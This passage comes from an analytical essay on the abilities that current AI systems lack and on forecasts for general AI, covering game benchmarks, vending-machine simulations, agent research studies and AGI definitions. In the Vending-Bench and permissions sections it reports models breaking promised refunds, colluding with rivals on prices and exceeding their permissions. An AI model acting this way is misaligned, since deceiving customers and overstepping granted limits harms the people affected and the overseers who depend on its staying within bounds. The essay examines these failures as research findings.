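Supporters of the extension view have the best claim to the result. The Provider Adapter contains no knowledge of the games, only a better way of keeping what the model has already worked out. Supporters of the hybrid view can reply that Astra succeeded by inventing symbols. Its notes used a compact algebraic shorthand for objects, positions and planned moves. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) went further by having models write each game's rules as a program, check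 it against what had happened so far, and use it to plan. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 95.4%, though the team reported this figure themselves and reran Sol on any game where it had scored below 80, keeping the better result. Having models write programs fits Chollet's version of the hybrid view better than Marcus's.

LeCun's position is harder to reconcile with the scores, because Astra explored, predicted and searched for a good plan, which he had said language models could not do. But the games use 16 colours and exact rules that never change, so they don't test his argument about predicting a continuous and partly unpredictable world. *DiG-bench* (2026) rebuilt the logic of five of the public games as short strings of text, and people no longer took fewer steps than the models. Some of the early gap may therefore have arisen because the models read pictures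 as grids of numbers, although the text games could not copy the spatial puzzles exactly.

Training on similar games could also explain part of the rise. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that Gemini 3, while solving one of the older ARC puzzles, used the correct code for the colours without having been told it. The foundation took this as a sign that the model had trained on a lot of ARC data. A company could also generate thousands of games like the 25 public ones and train on them. This training would be less useful for the semi-private games, which use mostly different mechanisms, but nobody outside OpenAI knows how much Astra trained on such games.

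Harnesses can also be too specialised to reveal much about general ability. Before the release, researchers at Duke University built a harness around a few public games. It raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another.

### Running a shop

A business lasts longer than a game and has goals that conflict. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) had language models run a simulated vending machine by ordering stock by email, setting prices and paying a daily fee. Each step was simple, but performance often deteriorated over a long run. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ended its five runs with an average of $2,218, compared with $844 for the one person who tried. Its worst run ended with $476, less than the $500 it had started with. In that run, the model assumed a delivery had arrived before it had, failed to restock the machine, decided to close the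 business and reported the continuing daily fee to the FBI as a crime.

The models could keep notes and search them. Backlund and Petersson also found no clear connection between the breakdowns and when the context window filled up, so running out of space doesn't explain them. The FBI episode looks more like the false note about valve A. The model formed one wrong belief about a delivery, never went back to check it, and made a series of reasonable-looking decisions based on it.

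Vending-Bench 2 is a harder version that runs for a simulated year and includes suppliers who try to cheat. Newer models do better on it. Andon Labs, which made both versions, reported average final balances of about $5,500 for Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025 and $8,000 for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. It estimated that a good strategy could make about $63,000. These models could therefore stay solvent for a year, but they were far from running the business well.

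Opus 4.6 also made some of its money dishonestly. It had been told to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance. It promised a customer a refund and then decided not to pay, and in a version with competing machines it arranged with its rivals to keep prices high. This is a failure of goal arbitration if the model should have understood that the owner still expected honesty. It could also be obedience to a badly written instruction, or a sign that the model didn't believe the customers were real. Dishonesty accounted for part of Opus 4.6's final balance, and *AutoVend* (2026), a newer simulation with machines at several sites, notes that a final balance reveals little about why an agent did well or badly.

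Anthropic and Andon Labs also had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small, real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. *Project Vend* (June 2025) reports that the shop lost money. When offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, Claude said only that it would keep the request in mind. It told customers to send payments to an account that didn't exist. An employee pointed out that a staff discount made little sense when almost all the customers were staff. Claude agreed and announced a plan to end discounts, but was offering them again within days.

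The discounts involve both memory and goals. Claude may have lost track of its plan, but Anthropic suspected that training as a helpful assistant had made it too willing to grant requests, which would be an example of the lopsided training discussed under conflicting goals. In *Project Vend: Phase two* (December 2025), newer Claude models with better records and tools mostly stopped having loss-making weeks. One of the most useful changes was making the shopkeeper follow procedures, such as checking prices and delivery times before answering a customer. But when an employee proposed agreeing in advance on a price for onions to be delivered months later, the AI shopkeeper was keen until another employee mentioned that a 1958 American law bans onion futures. The law, like the spectator in McClelland's bridge story, was a consideration that no list of duties would have included.

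Training can change the balance between a model completing a task and staying within its limits. OpenAI tested whether its models would exceed their permissions when given difficult or impossible tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. However, this is OpenAI's own test, and the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, reportedly didn't stay within its limits reliably.

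### Six days on an unpublished question

Research has no running score, so researchers have to judge which questions and results are worth pursuing. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, so the agents could not look up the answers. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when new data differ from the data a model was built for. The agents ran Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for using the model, extra money for experiments and full internet access. The researchers who wrote the two papers then reviewed the results as they would a submission to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference.

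The agents' papers scored 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept). The agents had done all the engineering, including running hundreds of experiments and repairing rented computers that kept crashing. This surprised most of the eleven collaborators the researchers had surveyed beforehand, nine of whom had expected the agents to get stuck in errors they could not fix. The researchers also found the agents' first ideas reasonable and close to their own.

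The agents went wrong when those ideas ran into difficulties. They tested them on small, artificial or hand-picked datasets, dropped them when the tests failed, and settled for narrower claims. One agent had planned to explore for 42 hours but chose its method after five. In the other run, the agent tried six approaches within 14 hours, then spent most of its remaining 110 hours defending the conclusion that nothing worked. The author who reviewed the resulting paper called that conclusion "a huge leap".

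| What happened | Ability most likely to be short |
|---|---|
| Agents broke rules on page limits and exploration time that they had acknowledged earlier | Memory |
| They ran experiments too small to settle the question | Imagination |
| They stopped with more than half the model budget unspent and papers below their own standard | Goal arbitration |
| They answered serious criticism by adding caveats | Imagination or goal arbitration |

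Memory seems the least important of the three. A bug in the harness wiped the agents' context 14 times in one run and five times in the other, and Kirgis and colleagues saw no difference in the quality of the papers. Two runs on different questions aren't enough to rule out an effect of memory, but reminders of the page limit would not have saved either paper.

The agents also had good advice from AI reviewers, which they consulted repeatedly and which raised many of the objections that the researchers later made. But the reviews listed the fatal problems alongside many minor ones, and the agents treated them all as about equally serious. This suggests that the agents' main weakness was in judging what mattered most, which is part of goal arbitration, although they may have seen the problem and been unable to think of a better experiment. The researchers disagree about whether the agents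 lacked creativity, lacked judgement or had simply become fixated on one idea. The agents did handle one conflict of goals well, giving up attractive claims when the evidence went against them. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented results.

A rerun of one question with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own harness had most of the same faults. The model found better data but spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days.

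The study has other limits besides its size. The reviewers knew that an AI system had written the papers, and they had already answered the questions in their own way. The instructions required a paper, so an agent couldn't report that it had failed. Some of the researchers acknowledge that they had publicly doubted that AI would soon improve itself without human help. The study also didn't test what a person could do in the same six days, and the authors had worked on their papers for months. The results are therefore stronger evidence that these agents couldn't do the authors' job than that they did worse than a person could in a week.

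Giving each group of agents only one kind of help would show more clearly which ability they lacked. One group would get regular reminders of the rules, another a person's ranking of the criticisms by importance, and a third a better experiment to run. If the ranking alone led to much better papers, the agents could already imagine good experiments and only needed help deciding which problems to fix first.

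### Robots in homes they have never seen

None of these agents had to handle physical objects, but the caretaker also had to find a stiff valve behind some pipes in a dim basement and turn it without breaking it. LeCun and other critics expect deep learning to have the most trouble with unfamiliar physical tasks like this.

In *π0.5* (2025), the robotics company Physical Intelligence tested a two-armed robot on wheels in three homes not seen in training. The robot put dishes in a sink, cleared clothes off the floor and tidied beds, sometimes working for 10 to 15 minutes. It runs on a language model that the company trained further on images and robot movements. The model first chooses a step in words, such as "pick up the plate", and then produces the movements. Only about 400 hours of its training data came from mobile robots doing housework. The rest included other robots' movements and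 pictures from the web.

The researchers also varied the number of homes in the training data. With about 100 homes, the robot did roughly as well in a new home as a version that had trained in that home. Its skills did transfer to new rooms and objects, which supports the extension view's idea that broader training generalises. However, the chores were familiar, and none involved a serious conflict between goals.

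The robot's mistakes also show how much depends on combining the abilities. It couldn't manage unfamiliar drawer handles, it could lose sight of a spill when its own arm was in the way, and it sometimes opened and closed the same drawer several times while putting things away. A person would remember having just closed the drawer, but the robot worked mostly from what its cameras showed at that moment, and the company suggested giving it more memory. Robots have improved since then, but a fair test of the caretaker's job would still need a building, a fault and a valve that are all new to the robot, along with a tenant who needs the water.

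## What the gaps imply for the arrival of general AI

An AI system running a night desk might forget everything it learned about the pipes and still order parts, answer the phone and write to tenants better than most people could. Whether such a system would count as general AI depends on the definition, and so does how long poor memory could delay general AI.

### Ten abilities worth ten points each

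*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI whose thinking is at least as versatile and skilled as a well-educated adult's. It scores systems on ten abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by studying how people's scores on many tests vary together. Each ability is worth 10 points, and a system that scores 100 counts as AGI.

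| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Long-term memory storage is the ability to keep learning new things. One sample question is about the plot of a film the user showed the system last weekend. GPT-5 also scored zero on adaptation, a one-point part of reasoning in which the system works out an unstated sorting rule from feedback on its answers.

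These scores are a year old. In August 2026 the project website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. Newer models would probably score higher on reasoning, given how well they now do on unfamiliar games.

The scheme gives very different weights to the abilities that the caretaker needed. Memory storage is worth 10 points but planning only 1, and intuitive physics appears mainly in a task of judging whether a video is plausible. There is no separate category for weighing conflicting goals, so a system could score 100 and still treat the dialysis patient badly.

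A total score can also hide a serious weakness. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, asks whether a system that retains nothing between sessions could be called generally intelligent, however many points it earns elsewhere. Hendrycks and colleagues, who share this worry, say a system that scored 90 with no memory storage would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend reporting all ten scores along with the total.

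*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) rescores the same data with other averages, including the geometric mean, which multiplies the scores instead of adding them. For ten abilities scored from 0 to 100, it is

(s₁ × s₂ × … × s₁₀)^(1/10).

A system that scores 100 out of 100 on nine abilities and 0 on memory has an ordinary average of 90 and a geometric mean of 0. If its memory score rises to 10, the ordinary average becomes 91 and the geometric mean about 79. The geometric mean therefore reveals the weakness but exaggerates the difference between no memory and very poor memory. Neither average is enough to determine how much memory a general AI needs.

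### Is GPT-6 Astra general AI?

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, Greg Brockman told reporters that people might eventually see it as the arrival of AGI. He personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, posted a few days later that "AGI has arrived".

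Gary Marcus replied that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions", according to Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*. But gleem reports in a forum post, in *On Progress Toward AGI*, that Marcus also wrote that several reports suggested Astra was a real advance. Marcus is one of Hendrycks's co-authors, and Forrester complains that he has since turned to a list of ten requirements from a bet, several of which seem closer to superintelligence than to AGI.

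OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". In Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here*, Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, objects that this definition builds in a value judgement about which work counts. OpenAI has also described AGI as systems "generally smarter than humans", and she asks which humans, at what, and with what tools and memory. Tools and memory matter in practice, since Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 depended heavily on its harness.

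Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, said he was very confident that people would find trivial things an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term". Walsh agreed, but added that OpenAI needs to "achieve" AGI to keep raising money.

ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It said it was not claiming that Astra had reached this standard, because its own games have fixed rules and a narrow format and don't represent how open-ended the real world is.

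Google's Blaise Agüera y Arcas thinks AGI arrived years ago. He told Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, that generality and level of intelligence are separate. In his view, the first large language models were barely articulate but still general, because people could ask them to do an open-ended range of things, unlike a pocket calculator, which is superhuman only within a narrow range. Joscha Bach, one of the researchers who made AGI a field, wants a system that learns better than people do from far less reading. Ben Goertzel has used Astra and says it only does things he could do himself, though faster, and lacks a creative spark.

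Google DeepMind researchers describe AGI in levels instead of setting a single threshold. Todd reports in *Do we already have AGI?* that even the 2025 update of their paper rated AI systems as "emerging" AGI, below "competent".

| Definition | Could a system qualify without lasting memory? |
|---|---|
| Open-ended range of tasks (Agüera y Arcas) | Yes |
| Better than people at most economically valuable work (OpenAI) | Only if notes are good enough for most jobs |
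| Full marks on ten abilities (Hendrycks and colleagues) | No |
| Any human skill, acquired as efficiently (ARC Prize) | Probably not, since some skills take years of practice |

Much of the dispute over Astra is therefore about how to define general AI. Brockman and Walsh could agree on every test result and still disagree about whether Astra qualifies. The factual question is whether a particular gap stops a system from meeting a particular definition, and for how long.

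### When the gap has to be closed

Hendrycks and colleagues compare intelligence to an engine whose weakest parts limit its power. If they are right, progress in mathematics can't make up for a missing memory, and general AI won't arrive until researchers solve the memory problem.

*Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* lists six problems: hierarchical planning, continual learning, learning from video, data efficiency, generalisation and reliability. It argues that how soon AGI arrives depends on how long each of them takes to solve. If each had a 50% chance of being solved by some date, independently of the others, the chance of all six being solved by then would be less than 2%. But the problems aren't independent, since a model that learned well from video, for example, might also plan better and need less data. The claim that language models have made no progress on any of the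 six is also hard to defend now that they can learn the rules of unfamiliar games.

Adam Khoja, a co-author of the AGI definition, is much more optimistic. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks*, Khoja and Hiscott (2025) sort the remaining gaps by how large an advance each one needs. They expect ordinary engineering to fix most of the problems with vision, hearing, speed, working memory and made-up facts. They think continual learning needs a breakthrough, but only one on the scale of the first reasoning models rather than the transformer.

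Khoja and Hiscott's evidence is strongest where scores were already rising. On part of a spatial reasoning test, GPT-4o scored 43.8% and GPT-5 70.8%, compared with 88.9% for people. Their evidence is weaker for intuitive physics, where the best models did only slightly better than chance at judging whether a video was physically plausible. Khoja and Hiscott expect general progress to help there too, but LeCun would see the same result as a reason for a new architecture.

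Even a new architecture might not take decades. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* estimates the wait with Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted t years will probably last about t more. In one common form, the chance that it ends within the next x years is

x / (t + x).

The transformer is nine years old, so by this formula an equally important advance has a 25% chance of arriving within three years (3/12) and a 50% chance within nine (9/18). For an advance as large as modern deep learning, which the essay dates to 2010, the chance reaches 25% after about five years and 50% after about sixteen. According to the essay, the next advance should come sooner, because the field has many more researchers and companies already have the computing power to scale up a new idea quickly.

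This is a good argument against assuming that general AI is decades away because it needs a new architecture. But the formula doesn't account for memory. The next major advance might, for instance, make models far cheaper without reducing catastrophic forgetting.

### When a workaround is enough

A system may also reach general AI by using something else in place of the missing ability. The night desk's file on the valves is one such workaround. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" and name two. One uses a huge context window in place of lasting memory, which they think takes a lot of computing power and fails on tasks that need weeks of accumulated context. The other searches documents, which they say is no substitute for a memory that keeps changing with experience.

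Their criticism fits the results from Continual Learning Bench, where the best combination of model and memory achieved only about a quarter of the possible gain. But a workaround might still be good enough. Burnell and colleagues measure what a system accomplishes, not how, so they would have no reason to reject a night desk that used excellent notes to learn the job as well as a new caretaker.

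OpenAI's economic definition is even easier to meet, because it covers only "most" work. A system might meet it if notes were enough for bookkeeping, programming and customer service, even if they were useless for learning the sound of a bad leak and the system therefore couldn't do the caretaker's job.

Workarounds seem less promising for conflicting goals than for imagination or memory. For example, a harness can force a model to warn a patient before it shuts off the water, but only if somebody has foreseen the conflict and written the check, which nobody will have done for a novel situation.

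### When AI systems help close the gap

AI systems could also shorten the delay by doing some of the research. According to Axios, OpenAI said Astra was its first model for which other models played a significant role in supervising training. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic said Claude had written more than 80% of the code the company merged in May. In a September post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February, though the company used its own models to make those ratings.

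OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the research priorities. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (September 2026) reports that among the four-to-eight-hour tasks the agents completed successfully, more than half needed human intervention.

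All these figures measure how much work AI systems do, and Anthropic has found no sustained twofold acceleration of progress. The two findings are compatible. If AI makes a share s of the research process k times faster, the whole process speeds up by a factor of

1 / [(1 − s) + s/k].

If writing code takes 30% of a project's time and AI does 80% of the coding instantly, the project takes 24% less time and runs about 1.3 times as fast. To double the speed, AI would have to eliminate half the total time, which would mean also cutting the time spent choosing questions, waiting for experiments and working out what the results mean.

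Research on memory may be particularly hard to speed up, because testing whether a system retains a lesson after six months could take six months. A simulated building would shorten the wait, but only if it were realistic enough for the lesson to matter. AI systems that do research may also need the abilities they are trying to create. The agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues, for example, could run experiments but failed to recognise which criticisms were fatal.

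AI systems could still have a larger effect later. They could try thousands of memory designs that people would never test, and they wouldn't need good judgement if an automatic test could identify the best one. The evidence from 2026 supports the view that AI speeds up research somewhat, but it doesn't yet justify assuming that AI systems will remove whatever obstacle remains.

### Putting numbers on the delay

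A simple formula combines these possibilities. For general AI by a chosen date, let p be the chance that the gap has to be closed, q the chance that researchers, with or without AI help, close it in time, and r the chance that everything else is ready. Then

chance of general AI by that date = r[(1 − p) + pq].

The term 1 − p covers cases in which a workaround is enough, and pq covers those in which the gap has to be closed and somebody closes it. If r is 0.7, p is 0.9 and q is 0.2, the result is

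0.7 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 0.196.

Raising q to 0.6 raises the result to 0.448. These inputs are illustrations, not estimates.

| Chance that the gap has to be closed (p) | Result if q = 0.2 | Result if q = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 53% | 62% |
| 0.9 | 20% | 45% |
| 1.0 | 14% | 42% |

A threefold improvement in the chance of solving memory adds about 8 percentage points when p is 0.3 and about 25 when p is 0.9. Two people who agree completely about the state of memory research can therefore give very different dates for general AI, because one thinks notes are enough and the other doesn't.

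The formula assumes that the three parts are independent, which is unlikely. If AI systems become good at research, for example, they will probably help with memory and with everything else. Suppose fast progress, with r at 0.95 and q at 0.7, is as likely as slow progress, with r at 0.45 and q at 0.1. Then r averages 0.7 and q averages 0.4. With p at 0.9, the formula gives 32% using those averages, but 39% if we calculate each case separately and average the results.

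In Khoja's forecast, p is almost certainly 1. He gives a 50% chance that a company will publicly release a model scoring above 95 on the AGI definition by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. The other nine abilities add up to at most 90, so such a model would need more than half marks for memory storage. His forecast therefore implies at least an 80% chance that continual learning will be largely solved by the end of 2030, unless graders start to accept notes. In a later comment on the republished article by Khoja and Hiscott, he said that newer models had made him more confident in these dates. His confidence is high given that his own article describes continual learning as the most uncertain of the gaps.

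### What researchers and forecasters expect

In a 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, about three-quarters of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. This is evidence against the simplest extension view, in which more computing and data are enough. It doesn't show which alternative the respondents preferred, since someone who expected language models to succeed with better memory could have given the same answer. The survey also predates most of the 2026 results.

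Forecasts of dates are hard to compare because the events differ.

| Forecaster | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Khoja | Score above 95 on ten abilities | 50% by end of 2028, 80% by end of 2030 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "Weakly general AI" | August 2028 |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | "First general AI system" | October 2032 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | Better than top professionals at all mainly non-physical jobs | Median 2047, if before 2100 |
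| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | The same | Median 2050, if before 2100 |

80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* says the definition of AGI used by Metaculus, a website where anyone can make forecasts, is both too strict and too loose. It includes robotics, which an AI system wouldn't need for remote office work, but it doesn't require working towards a goal over a long period or having new scientific insights. A system with a poor memory might therefore qualify. The Metaculus forecasters also seem to be unusually interested in AI.

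The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) uses a much more demanding standard, which requires AI to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. Experts and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of predicting world events) both put the chance of this happening before 2100 at about 80%, and their dates assume that it does. On that assumption, experts gave a 25% chance of it happening by 2039, or roughly 20% overall (0.8 × 0.25).

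According to FutureSearch, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the forecasting group AI Futures moved their dates later during 2025, then earlier in early 2026 because of Anthropic's rapid progress. FutureSearch compares forecasters by when they expect AI to be able to do most purely cognitive work better, faster and more cheaply than people, though it admits that this definition fits some of their forecasts only loosely. This standard is lower than the Forecasting Research Institute's, which covers every occupation rather than most work.

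These dates don't show how much delay the forecasters expect from memory, imagination or conflicting goals. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel wrote more than 460,000 words explaining their answers in its first three surveys. But a median date combines forecasts from people who worry about memory with forecasts from people who worry about regulation or cost. Khoja's forecast is more useful here because he derives it from named gaps. Demis Hassabis also names gaps, including continual learning, but he said in early 2026 that AGI could arrive in five years, so he evidently doesn't expect them to take decades to close.

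The experts' timelines may also be long because they expect AI progress in general to be slow. Their median forecast for when AI will complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success was 2030, while the superforecasters' was 2028. On the rough calculation from METR's time horizons, Claude Mythos Preview was already about one doubling short of that target in March 2026. The experts could easily be years too late on this forecast and still be right about general AI, because eight-hour software tasks don't test whether a system remembers what it learned months earlier.
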